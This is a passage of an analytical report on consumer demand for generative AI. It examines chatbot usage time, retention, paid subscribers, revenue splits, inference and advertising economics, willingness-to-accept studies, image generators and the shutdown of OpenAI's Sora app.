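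Total hours also combine the number of users with the time each one spends. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Claude's figure had risen by 40 minutes and Gemini's by 14.

Time per *daily* user can produce a different ranking. In Apptopia data for January 2026, reported by Fortune, Claude came first at 34.7 minutes. *GenAI Chatbots*, Apptopia's August brief (Blacker, 2026), put ChatGPT at about 22 minutes a day in the United States. Dividing minutes per month by minutes per day of use suggests that the average ChatGPT user opens the app on about ten days a month and the average Claude user on three or four. These estimates are rough because the inputs come from different firms, months and countries. Still, ten days is close to the 11 implied by Yipit's 36%, which makes both figures more believable.

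Average time per user can rise because light users leave. If five people spend two minutes a day in an app and five spend six, the average is four minutes. If the first five quit, the average rises to six, though the others spend no more time than before. Something like this may have happened in the United States in August 2026. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), Apptopia's September brief, reports that daily users of chatbot apps fell 3.9% while time per user, excluding Grok, grew 6.8%. But departures can't be the whole explanation, because alone they can only reduce total time, and multiplying the two changes gives a rise of almost 3%.

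The year before, by contrast, TechCrunch's *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* reported that American users' time per day in ChatGPT had dropped 22.5% since July 2025, while fewer of them were abandoning the app. Users could spend less time in a chatbot app without leaving it if its answers got to the point sooner.

### What the message records add

For the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's own records to examine what people do in those minutes. TheTL study covers consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* mentions a sample of 1.5 million conversations, while AI Humanist's *More personal, less professional* describes a main dataset of 1.1 million randomly selected messages. To protect privacy, the researchers used automated tools to sort the messages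 by topic and purpose and didn't read any themselves.

Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. These needs recur, which is encouraging for lasting demand. People who came only to be amused would presumably have sent more jokes and role-play. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reported that the balance between work and other use was still following its earlier trend.

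The study also tracked how many messages each cohort sent. Total messages rose from about 451 million a day in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion a year later. OpenAI's summary emphasises that cohorts became more active over time. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a news story about the study, activity among established users had stopped growing by June 2025, and new users accounted for much of the recent increase in the total. Both accounts fit a pattern in which people use ChatGPT more for a while and then level off. That pattern is consistent with habit, but it also means that further growth depends on attracting new users.

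In June 2026 OpenAI published an update based on 0.1% of the accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days, and they had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data end on 31 May, so only people who joined before December could have reached six months, and these figures cover only about six weeks of sign-ups.

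OpenAI compared users with their own earlier activity, but it doesn't make clear whether people who had stopped using ChatGPT were counted as zeros in the average. If they were, a 50% rise is remarkable, because the remaining users must have more than made up for everyone who left. Otherwise, the figure describes only the people who stayed. OpenAI did not include the share of accounts still active after six months, which would show how many users stayed.

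### "A mile wide but an inch deep"

The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes the best-known argument that all this use is shallow in *How will OpenAI compete?* He argues that ChatGPT is free, famous and easy to open, and most of its users know how it works, but the vast majority have not made it a daily habit. He cites figures from OpenAI's end-of-year promotion suggesting that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. These users have little reason to stay with ChatGPT, because their friends aren't on it and rival chatbots look the same to them. A better model may not lead people to use it more if they can't think of anything to ask.

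Evans adds in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* that social media companies learned long ago to distrust weekly and monthly counts. If a person opened WhatsApp only once a month, the app wasn't really working for them. Evans asks why OpenAI, whose chief executive knows this, keeps announcing weekly users instead of daily ones. OpenAI's silence about its daily count suggests that the number is less impressive.

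The 1,000-message figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The chart in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) uses self-reported totals. It also covers a year in which ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between February and October, so at least half of October's users had not been weekly users in February. Someone who joined in October and sent ten messages a day would have finished the year below 1,000. Evans also says that 80% of users use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but this doesn't follow, because someone who sent 900 messages in the year, at three per chat, would have had 300 chats, nearly one a day.

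Even with those corrections, use is very uneven. The 2.6 billion daily messages in June 2025 average almost four per weekly user, so if most people send fewer than three, a minority must send a great many. Apptopia's tiers show the same pattern.

Shallow use is a reasonable worry for Evans's main question, which is whether OpenAI can hold off Google and Meta. In one week of March 2026, after news of OpenAI's work with the US Defense Department, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate about 202% above average while installations of Claude rose, according to Sensor Tower figures in ZDNet Korea's *역대 최단 10억명 챗GPT, 1년 만에 점유율 절반 흔들렸다* (2026). But someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude is still using a chatbot, so this kind of switching doesn't reduce demand for chatbots.

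Infrequent use can also be valuable. Ana used a chatbot on only two days in June, but on one of them it helped her understand her lease. People don't open map or banking apps for fun either, but they would be annoyed to lose them. Evans is right that most people use chatbots lightly, and light users are easier to lose, but this doesn't show that they are about to leave.

### Giveaways, defaults and homework

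Some users stay for reasons that have little to do with wanting the product. Suppose a phone company gives two million customers a free year of a chatbot's paid plan. They have no reason to cancel, so nearly all of them will still hold the subscription in month eleven, including those who have never opened the app. The first evidence of whether they would pay for it comes in month thirteen, after the free year ends. Free plans for students work the same way, except that some recipients will graduate and lose their main reason for using the product. It helps to check whether a retention figure refers to people who still have a plan or people who still use it.

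Building an assistant into products people already use also keeps them counted as users. Sensor Tower found that twice as many American Android users reached Gemini through the phone's operating system as through its separate app, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT growth slows as Google's Gemini accelerates*. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* suggests that Meta reached its reported billion monthly AI users mostly by putting the assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Apptopia finds that the separate Meta AI app has churn of 53% and only about 9.5 minutes of use a day.

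People can keep using a feature for years because it is the default, but they may stop when the company moves the button. Putting a feature in a popular product doesn't guarantee that people will use it, either. Yipit estimated in late 2025 that only about 2% of Google Search's weekly users were using AI Mode.

Some people use a chatbot because a teacher or employer expects them to. The high share of non-work messages suggests that employers drive less of this use, but "non-work" includes homework. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the study, reported in the newsletter forklightning that tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, more than 260 million a day, and that the number rose and fell with the school year.

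Apptopia's count of daily American chatbot users, which excludes Microsoft's Copilot, peaked in May 2026 and fell over the next three months, to 13.9% below the peak in August. The market was still larger than a year earlier. School holidays may explain part of the drop. If they were the cause, most of the loss should reverse in the autumn. Comparing September with the previous September, rather than with August, would test this.

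Usage is becoming less dependent on students. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that, among users who had stated their age, those over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country.

### DeepSeek in the United States

A temporary surge in users can look like lasting demand, as it did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Its mobile app came out on 25 January 2025 and was the 14th most used AI app in the world within five days. In February it was second, with 15% as many mobile users as ChatGPT. Moore attributed its growth among technical users to strong results on reasoning tests and to the company's claim that training had cost only $5.6 million.

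Moore found at the time that these weren't "empty downloads". In an average week, DeepSeek's users opened the app slightly more often than users of Claude or Perplexity, and spent slightly longer in it. But TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had "effectively collapsed in the US" by March 2026, though it gives no figure for the fall. Engagement figures from an app's first few weeks cover only new users, so they can't show whether those users will stay.

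DeepSeek kept its users elsewhere. TBPN Digest attributes DeepSeek's high global ranking to China and Russia, although more than half of its web traffic comes from other countries. Sensor Tower still ranked DeepSeek among the top three AI assistant apps by total time spent in early 2026, ahead of Claude, whose users are more often on the web.

A smaller surge followed in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Downloads of the Kimi app passed those of Grok for one day. By September, Apptopia had judged Kimi's numbers too small to include in the monthly comparison.

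## Reading revenue

Paying $20 a month for a chatbot is stronger evidence of demand than using one for free, because the money could have been spent on something else. But it is hard to find out how many people pay, and how much, because AI companies also sell to businesses, and most revenue figures in the news combine business and consumer sales.

### Consumer and business revenue

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has published detailed accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Most of that growth did not come from consumers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based on the same accounts, puts subscriptions at $6.9 billion, or 21% of revenue, in the first nine months of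 2026. The other 79% came from usage charges, mainly to developers and companies. Subscriptions also include seats that employers buy for their staff. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

OpenAI also filed for a share listing in June 2026, but confidentially (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*), so the split between its consumer and business revenue comes from executives' remarks and outside estimates. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said business clients brought in 40% of revenue and expected that to reach 50% by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. Sacra already puts the business share above half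 in its profile of OpenAI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $40 billion in July, so consumer revenue, including advertising, was probably a little under $20 billion a year.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies.

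Mixing the two kinds of revenue also distorts estimates of revenue per user. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, an investor note from the data firm PitchBook, estimates that OpenAI earns $33 to $40 a month from each subscriber. The low end comes from dividing all of OpenAI's first-quarter revenue, $5.7 billion, by 55 million subscribers, even though that total includes payments from developers. If consumers supplied 60% of the revenue, as Friar's figure implies, the average was about $21 a month, much closer to the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus, the main consumer plan.

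### The paying share

In February 2026 OpenAI announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers and about 900 million weekly users, a paying share of about 5.6%, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The share was about 5% the previous July, when 35 million people paid for the Plus or Pro plans, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030*.

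By December 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 100 million payers, about twice its February figure. The new total includes business plans, which the February figure left out, as Kowalski (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. A fairer comparison would add to the February figure the more than nine million paying business users that OpenAI had then, according to DoNews.

| Date | Who counts as paying | Payers | Weekly users | Paying share |
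|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Plus and Pro subscribers | 35m | about 700m | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | Consumers | 50m | 900m | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | Consumers and businesses | 59m | 900m | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | Consumers and businesses | 100m | 1,200m | 8.3% |

On the same basis, the number of payers still grew by about 70% in nine months, much faster than the number of users.

The share of weekly users who were paying consumers in December is uncertain. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divide between individuals and businesses, or whether they include education accounts. If there were still only nine million business seats, the share would be 7.6%. If there were 30 million, it would be 5.8%, hardly higher than in February. Business revenue has been growing faster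 than other revenue, so the number of seats has probably risen a good deal.

The average subscriber may also be paying less. In January 2026 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Go worldwide, at $8 a month in the United States and at local prices elsewhere. A Go subscriber adds as much to the subscriber count as someone on the $200 Pro plan. OpenAI once projected that 8.5% of its weekly users would subscribe by 2030. The reported share has nearly reached that already, but 8.5% would bring in much less revenue if most of those subscribers were on Go rather than Plus.

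Other products have a higher share of paying users. Sensor Tower estimated that 13% of Claude's users pay, more than twice ChatGPT's share in February. Claude attracts many programmers and office workers, who can recover the cost of a subscription in a few hours of saved work. It also has fewer casual users, who lower the percentage. If 100 million people began using the free version, Claude's paying share would drop sharply even if no subscribers left.

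The 13% is hard to convert into a number of people because estimates of monthly users differ. Sensor Tower's own count of 245 million would give 32 million paying users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* cites 56 million, which would give about seven million. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in roughly $770 million a month over the first nine months of 2026, or $24 per paying user if there are 32 million and $105 if there are seven million. Claude's cheapest paid plan for individuals costs $20 when billed monthly, so 32 million seems more plausible, though business seats and $200 plans make this a rough check.

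Moore reported Yipit's estimate that ChatGPT had eight times as many paid subscribers in the United States as Claude in January 2026, and four times as many as Gemini. Both rivals had more than tripled their subscribers in a year.

People may pay more readily when AI is part of a tool they already buy. Moore found that at Notion, a note-taking and workplace app, the share of paying customers who also pay for AI rose from 20% to over 50% in a year. But many of those customers are employers, and a company can raise such a figure by moving AI features into a plan people would have bought anyway.

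### What app stores record

Sensor Tower estimates that consumer spending in AI apps rose from about $1.83 billion in the first half of 2025 to over $4.2 billion a year later. These figures largely exclude business contracts, so they are a better guide to consumer demand than companies' total revenue. Spending grew by about 130%, slightly faster than the time people spent in the apps. If the spending and time figures cover the same apps, users paid about 12 cents per hour of use in the first half of 2026, compared with 11 cents a year earlier.

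App-store figures leave out people who subscribe on a company's website, as many do. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $12.4 billion. If half of that came from consumers, they paid OpenAI about $6.2 billion. The app-store total of $4.2 billion would be about $2 billion short of that even if all of it had gone to ChatGPT, and some of it certainly went to other companies.

These omissions can affect growth rates too. Apple and Google take a commission on purchases in their stores, so AI companies have a reason to send customers to the web. If a customer cancels a $20-a-month subscription on her iPhone and buys the same plan in a browser for the same price, an app-store estimate falls by $20 a month even though her spending hasn't changed. App-store estimates also leave out plans included in phone contracts and purchases in most of the app stores that Android users in China rely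 on.

### Subscribers who cancel

A churn rate is only meaningful if the period is stated. If 5% of subscribers cancel every month, 46% of the original group will have gone after a year. Rolfes puts OpenAI's churn at 41% a year, or about 4.3% a month if the rate is constant. At that rate, a company with 55 million subscribers needs to sign up more than 22 million people a year to avoid shrinking.

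Moore is much more positive and, citing Yipit's panel of American consumers, describes both ChatGPT's and Gemini's retention of paying subscribers as "best-in-class".

Both claims could be true, because one is a ranking and the other is a rate. If a typical consumer subscription lost 60% of its customers in a year, a product that lost 41% would be among the best. The claims may also cover different people, since Yipit's panel is American and OpenAI has sold its cheap Go plan heavily in countries such as India, where subscribers may join and cancel more often.

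Churn also depends on which subscribers are counted. If a chatbot has 10 million long-standing subscribers, of whom 20% cancel in a year, and 10 million new ones, of whom 60% cancel, its churn is 20% for the old subscribers, 60% for the new ones and 40% overall. Churn figures can also differ in how they count people who cancel and return, just as retention figures can differ in how they count people with gaps in use.

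Neither estimate is strong enough to establish ChatGPT's subscriber churn, though it is probably low for a consumer subscription. Rolfes gives no source or method for the 41%. Yipit's ranking comes from an identifiable panel, but Moore is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026.

Figures for business customers can't replace the missing consumer figures. Rolfes reports that OpenAI keeps 88% of its enterprise customers after a year, but companies sign contracts, while individuals can cancel at the end of any month. In a note on Anthropic, PitchBook (2026) similarly contrasts contractual retention with consumers' behavioural retention.

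Anthropic also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much in total. The figure can be high even if many customers leave. If ten firms each spent $1 million last year, and five left while the other five raised their spending to $18 million each, net revenue retention would still be 900%.

### What it costs to serve people

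Every answer uses computing power, a running cost the industry calls inference. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million people who don't pay. If that is an annual figure, each free user costs about $3.20 a year, or 27 cents a month. The estimate is shaky, partly because Rolfes counts only 905 million weekly users, including those who pay.

An upper limit on the cost of serving a free user is easier to estimate. Sacra reports that OpenAI's inference costs were $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. If OpenAI spent the whole $14.1 billion on 900 million free users, each would cost $1.30 a month. The true cost must be lower, since paying customers and developers use a large part of that computing power.

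Rolfes gives more alarming figures for paying users, putting the cost of serving one subscriber at $78 to $89 a month and OpenAI's break-even price at about $80, four times the price of Plus. These figures seem to come from dividing nearly all of OpenAI's spending by its number of subscribers. That spending includes research on future models, which costs the same whether or not one more person signs up. Rolfes also puts the computing cost of delivering OpenAI's products at $3.8 billion for the first quarter. Divided among 55 million subscribers, that is $23 a month per subscriber, which includes the cost of serving developers and free users. An average subscription therefore probably covers its running costs but contributes much less than OpenAI needs for research.

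OpenAI projected in February that it would spend $25 billion more cash than it took in during 2026. If it tried to close that gap by raising prices for 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, it would have to charge them about $41, assuming everyone stayed. If a quarter of them left, the price would have to be about $54, ignoring the savings from serving fewer people, and more subscribers would leave at that price.

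No company is likely to raise its prices that abruptly, and part of the $25 billion is investment in future products. But the example shows why the number of subscribers may fall if they have to cover more of the costs. The size of the gap is uncertain. Rolfes, using the February projections, puts OpenAI's total cash burn through 2030 at $665 billion, whereas Sacra cites a September Financial Times report that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

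Companies would probably lose many free users if they charged them even 27 cents a month, because those users would have to enter card details and several rivals would still be free. They are more likely to tighten the limits on free use, for example by allowing fewer messages or offering a weaker model. User counts might barely change at first, even though people were getting less.

### Cheaper answers and advertising

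Companies may never need to charge most users if the cost of answering them keeps falling. The best public evidence of that cost is the price OpenAI charges developers per token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. According to Sacra, a million tokens of input to GPT-4 cost $30 when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and a million tokens of output cost $60. In October 2026 the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10, and the small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50.

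At these prices, a chatbot answer that uses 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would have cost 6 cents with GPT-4, and it costs 0.7 cents with Sol and 0.035 cents with Luna. A free user who asks for 100 such answers a month would have cost $6 in 2023 and would cost 3.5 cents on Luna. Rolfes wrote in June that OpenAI could become profitable by cutting the cost of each query by 60% to 75%. Luna's price fell by about 90% in one generation.

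OpenAI could, however, be setting these prices below cost to win developers. Users also ask for more as answers get cheaper. A request that once produced three paragraphs may now start an agent that searches the web and edits files for half an hour, using many times as many tokens. That helps explain why OpenAI's projected inference bill rose by two-thirds in a year while its prices were falling. Cheaper models can very likely keep simple chat free, but they may not do the same for long, complicated tasks.

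Advertising could cover part of the cost of free users. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Sacra reports that they were bringing in an annualised $1 billion by August, ten times the rate in late March. That is about a dollar a year for each free user, or roughly a third of the $2.9 billion that Rolfes estimates free users cost. If costs per user stay near that estimate, OpenAI would need about three times as much advertising to cover them, and users would have to tolerate it.

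OpenAI's forecasts are far more ambitious, at $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. The 2026 forecast already looks out of reach. Even if advertising had earned revenue at the August rate since launch, it would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of that month. OpenAI would then have needed nearly $2 billion in the last four months of the year, a monthly average of almost six times the August rate.

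Meeting the 2030 forecast would require about $42 a year from each non-paying user if OpenAI reaches its projected 2.6 billion weekly users. Rolfes points out that Google took around 17 years to reach $100 billion in advertising revenue and Meta around 15. OpenAI doesn't show ads in conversations about health and politics or to users it believes are under 18, which leaves it with less ad space to sell. In November it reportedly signed agreements with two advertising companies to help fill unsold space.

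At present costs, OpenAI would probably need only a few billion dollars a year, not $100 billion, to keep a basic chatbot free. That is a plausible target for a business that reached $1 billion in about six months.

### What people would accept to give it up

Revenue leaves out what a product is worth to people who use it for free. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Economists can measure it for free products by offering people money to stop using them.

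In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tested this method on digital services such as search engines and social media. They gave each participant a choice, such as keeping Facebook for a month or giving it up for a stated sum. They varied the sum at random between participants to estimate how many people would accept each amount. In some experiments they enforced a few of the choices to discourage careless answers.

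Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million adult users and 12 months gives about $97 billion a year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year.

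The $98 average is consistent with only about one in twenty ChatGPT users paying $20 for Plus, even though it is nearly five times that price. The experiment asked people to give up generative AI altogether, whereas a subscription only buys a better version of something they can have for free. A person could value the free chatbot at $98 a month and the upgrade at $3. A small number of people who depend on AI for their work can also pull the average far above what a typical user would want for giving it up.

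People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In the 2019 study, the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, a sum very few people could or would pay for a subscription. Hypothetical offers widen this gap because participants lose nothing by naming a high price.

Some of the value may reflect pressure to keep up with others. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues studied university students who used TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. The same may not hold for chatbots, which are useful even to people whose friends don't use them. Still, a student whose classmates all write their essays with ChatGPT might want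 a lot of money to give it up, yet prefer that none of them had it.

These studies are evidence that many people would miss generative AI if it disappeared, which user counts alone can't establish. They are much weaker evidence of what any one company could charge. If OpenAI started charging for ordinary ChatGPT, its users could switch to Gemini and keep most of the $98 in value.

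## Image and video generators

People can make AI images in a dedicated product such as Midjourney or in a chatbot they already use for other things. Analysts can estimate how many people visit or pay for Midjourney. For image-making inside ChatGPT or Gemini, they usually have only the total number of images made, which the company announces when it is large.

Neither figure measures how many people want AI images. Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT for a birthday card picture and only likes the twelfth version. She adds 12 to the count of images but isn't counted as a user of any image generator. If she also visits Midjourney's website without making a picture, she still counts as a visitor there.

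People often make repeated attempts. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.5 requests per conversation in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a Google study of 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. People started again from nearly the same request in 17% to 21% of conversations in the ten countries where this was most common.

### ChatGPT's image surge

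OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in late March 2025, and people used it to imitate the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. The following Monday, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week, about five each. ChatGPT had around 400 million weekly users in February, so probably no more than a third of its users made an image in that week.

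ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about 12% a month from February to July, and then by just under 5% a month until October. The surge came during the period of faster growth, but some of that growth would have happened anyway, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the people who joined to make images stayed.

People kept making images after the craze ended. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, which summarizes the research by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that multimedia rose from 2% of messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025. By 2026 ChatGPT's users were making about 1.5 billion images a week, twice as many as in the launch week. That is 1.25 to 1.7 images per weekly user, depending on the month, compared with at most 1.75 in the launch week.

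Most of these images were free to the people who made them, so the surge doesn't show how many people would have paid the price OpenAI charged developers. In April 2025 that price was about 7 cents for a medium-quality image, or about 35 cents for five.

### Nano Banana

Google released its Nano Banana image model in August 2025. In its first week, people made 200 million images with it, and 10 million people used the Gemini app for the first time. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that the total had passed 50 billion images by May 2026. That averages about 1.3 billion a week, more than six times the first week's total, though the 50 billion may include images that other companies' software requested from Google.

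Gemini's monthly users also kept increasing after the initial craze ended, and grew slightly faster between February and July 2026 than in the previous four months. Moore and Moore called the image models a big driver of Gemini's growth in late 2025. But the 10 million newcomers were only 1.5% of the 650 million monthly users that Google reported in October, so the total would hardly have changed even if they had all left.

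Nelson's *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads* compares the two launches using estimates from the app data firm Appfigures. In the table, "extra" downloads and spending are those above each app's level before the launch.

| | ChatGPT images | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the first week | 700m | 200m |
| Extra downloads in 28 days | 12m | 22m |
| Extra app spending in 28 days | $70m | $181,000 |
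| Images per week later on | about 1.5bn | about 1.3bn |

ChatGPT's extra $70 million equals 3.5 million monthly payments for the $20 Plus plan, and some of it may have come from existing users who upgraded. Gemini's extra spending was less than a cent per extra download. App-store estimates miss plans bought on the web, but Google's image tool seems to have led few new users to pay.

Nelson also found that image and video launches brought 6.5 times as many extra downloads as new text models. This comparison leaves out DeepSeek, whose January 2025 release brought 28 million, more than either image launch. Image and video features get people to install an app, but downloads don't show whether they keep using it.

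### Trends and recurring needs

Some image-making follows a craze for one style of picture, which can last a few weeks, and some meets a recurring need, such as a shop's new product photographs every season. Knowing the share of each helps in judging whether demand will last.

The Google study is the best evidence on this, although the researchers never saw the images or read the requests. They used software to group conversations from early 2026 by topic. Of 831 topics, 375 were social or viral, such as age-progression portraits and fake football broadcasts. The rest included product photographs on white backgrounds, restaurant menus, floor plans and school worksheets. In the marketing conversations that the software could assess, most brands were original, fictional or not recognized by Gemini, which suggests that many belonged to small or planned businesses.

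The 375 is a count of topics, and one topic may contain far more conversations than another, so it doesn't follow that 45% of image-making is viral. The researchers also dropped recreational topics that didn't match a known trend, so ordinary hobby use is missing. They could not tell whether users came back or would otherwise have used Photoshop. Still, people were using the tool for many tasks that recur. Some of this is business demand that passes through a consumer app, and some of the pictures presumably end up in advertisements.

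### Midjourney and the stand-alone generators

Chatbots' image tools have taken much of the audience of the older, stand-alone generators. In September 2023, seven of the nine creative tools on Moore's first web ranking were image generators. In the ranking based on January 2026 data, Moore counts only three left: Leonardo, Ideogram and CivitAI. Video, music and voice products had replaced the others. Moore's count omits Midjourney, which was still in the ranking, so the number may be four.

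Midjourney fell from the top ten to 46th, or to 43rd according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market*. Part of the drop comes from a rule change. The 2025 edition excluded products such as Canva and Notion that had added AI to an existing service, and the 2026 edition allowed them. Even if all six newly eligible products that Moore names ranked above Midjourney, it would still have fallen to about 40th under the old rules.

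People originally used Midjourney through the chat platform Discord, and it opened its own website only in August 2024, according to Contrary Research. Counts of web visits therefore missed most of its use in 2023. Its rank fell even though the new website should have raised it.

Demand for AI images can grow even while stand-alone generators lose users. If 6 million of a generator's 10 million users moved to a chatbot where 100 million other people had also started making pictures, the number of people making AI images would rise from 10 million to 110 million. The rankings for music and voice support the explanation that users moved to chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini had put less effort into music and voice, and the music generator Suno held its place at 15th.

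Midjourney's revenue suggests it has kept a group of committed customers. It took in $200 million in 2023 with 40 employees, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6*, and in March 2026 The Information described it as profitable. Its plans cost $10 to $120 a month, and it has no advertising business or free chatbot to support it.

Later revenue figures for Midjourney are unreliable. Latka, a database of software companies, lists $500 million in revenue and 100,000 customers. That would be $5,000 a year per customer, but the most expensive plan costs $1,440 a year. Sacra estimates 1.4 million subscribers paying about $30 a month, or roughly $500 million a year, but the revenue it reports is the $200 million from 2023. Outsiders can't tell from these figures whether Midjourney's revenue has grown since its rank fell. Even Sacra's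 higher subscriber estimate is about 1% of the number of people who made images in ChatGPT in the feature's launch week.

### Do CapCut's users count?

Editing apps such as CapCut could add hundreds of millions of people to the total. CapCut has 736 million monthly mobile users, and its most popular features, according to Moore, are background removal, AI effects, automatic captions and text-to-video generation. OpenAI put Canva's users at 230 million in April 2025.

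These features don't all reflect the same kind of demand. Typing a description to get a video clip is using generative AI in the ordinary sense, but people who add captions want a transcript of words they have already spoken and may not think of it as AI.

The ranking gives CapCut 736 million monthly users but doesn't show how many of them used a generative feature, which would be the sensible number to count. If 10% made something with text-to-video, that would be 74 million people, compared with 442 million if 60% did. The gap between those estimates is larger than the audience of any stand-alone generator, so including all of CapCut's users would make the category's total almost meaningless. It is safer to treat the 736 million as the number of people who could easily try these features.

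Canva was absent from the ranking in August 2025 and third on the web list in the next edition, mainly because the definition of which products qualify had changed. A better sign of demand for AI would be the share of Canva's customers who pay extra for it, or who cancel when it is removed from their plan.

### Sora

OpenAI's Sora app was a test of demand for a social network made entirely of AI video. Users could put their own likeness into clips and scroll through other people's. The app came out in September 2025, spent 20 days at the top of the US App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, even though people needed an invitation to use it.

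Sora's monthly downloads then rose to 3.2 million in November, before falling to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. IBTimes UK reports about 1.1 million for February. The December fall was a bad sign because, as ForkLog pointed out, downloads usually rise when people get new phones for the holidays.

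Downloads count only new users, so an app's downloads can fall while its audience grows. Moore made roughly this argument about Sora in March 2026, citing a Sensor Tower estimate of more than 3 million daily users. Other estimates are much lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the app peaked at about one million users and soon fell to around 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives similar figures and specifies that they are daily users. Fast Company Middle East cites an outside estimate of just over a million weekly users in early 2026, and Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts monthly users at about 5 million.

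The 3 million figure is probably wrong. It is larger than the weekly estimate and hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's own finding that fewer than 8% of users were still active at day 30. ForkLog reports 9.6 million downloads by the end of January. At 8% retention, fewer than 770,000 of those people would use the app on a given day a month after joining. Even if all 1.2 million of January's newcomers opened it daily, the total would be below 2 million. Moore and Moore gave a higher download figure, 12 million by mid-December, but that is still too low to explain 3 million users. They also put day-30 retention for top consumer apps above 30%, about four times Sora's.

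OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It scheduled the app to close in April and the developer service in September. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before either company paid the other.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited the need to focus and growing demand for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described a wider shift towards coding and business customers. These explanations are believable because video was expensive. According to the Journal's report, Sora cost about $1 million a day, which is about $6 a month for each of its 5 million monthly users, compared with at most $1.30 for a free ChatGPT user.

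Sora's retention was poor, though, so we can't attribute its closure to computing power alone. OpenAI would have found it harder to drop an app that people opened every day. It also decided against adding video generation to ChatGPT, so Sora's users did not move to a larger OpenAI product, as many people who make images had done.

Sora's failure is stronger evidence against AI video as a social network than against AI video in general. Moore found that the Chinese video generators Kling AI, Hailuo and Pixverse had built real audiences by January 2026. Google Labs, where people could use the Veo 3 video model, had risen from 36th to 25th on the web list. These products mainly attract people who want to make a clip and post it elsewhere.

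### Vibes and the larger video apps

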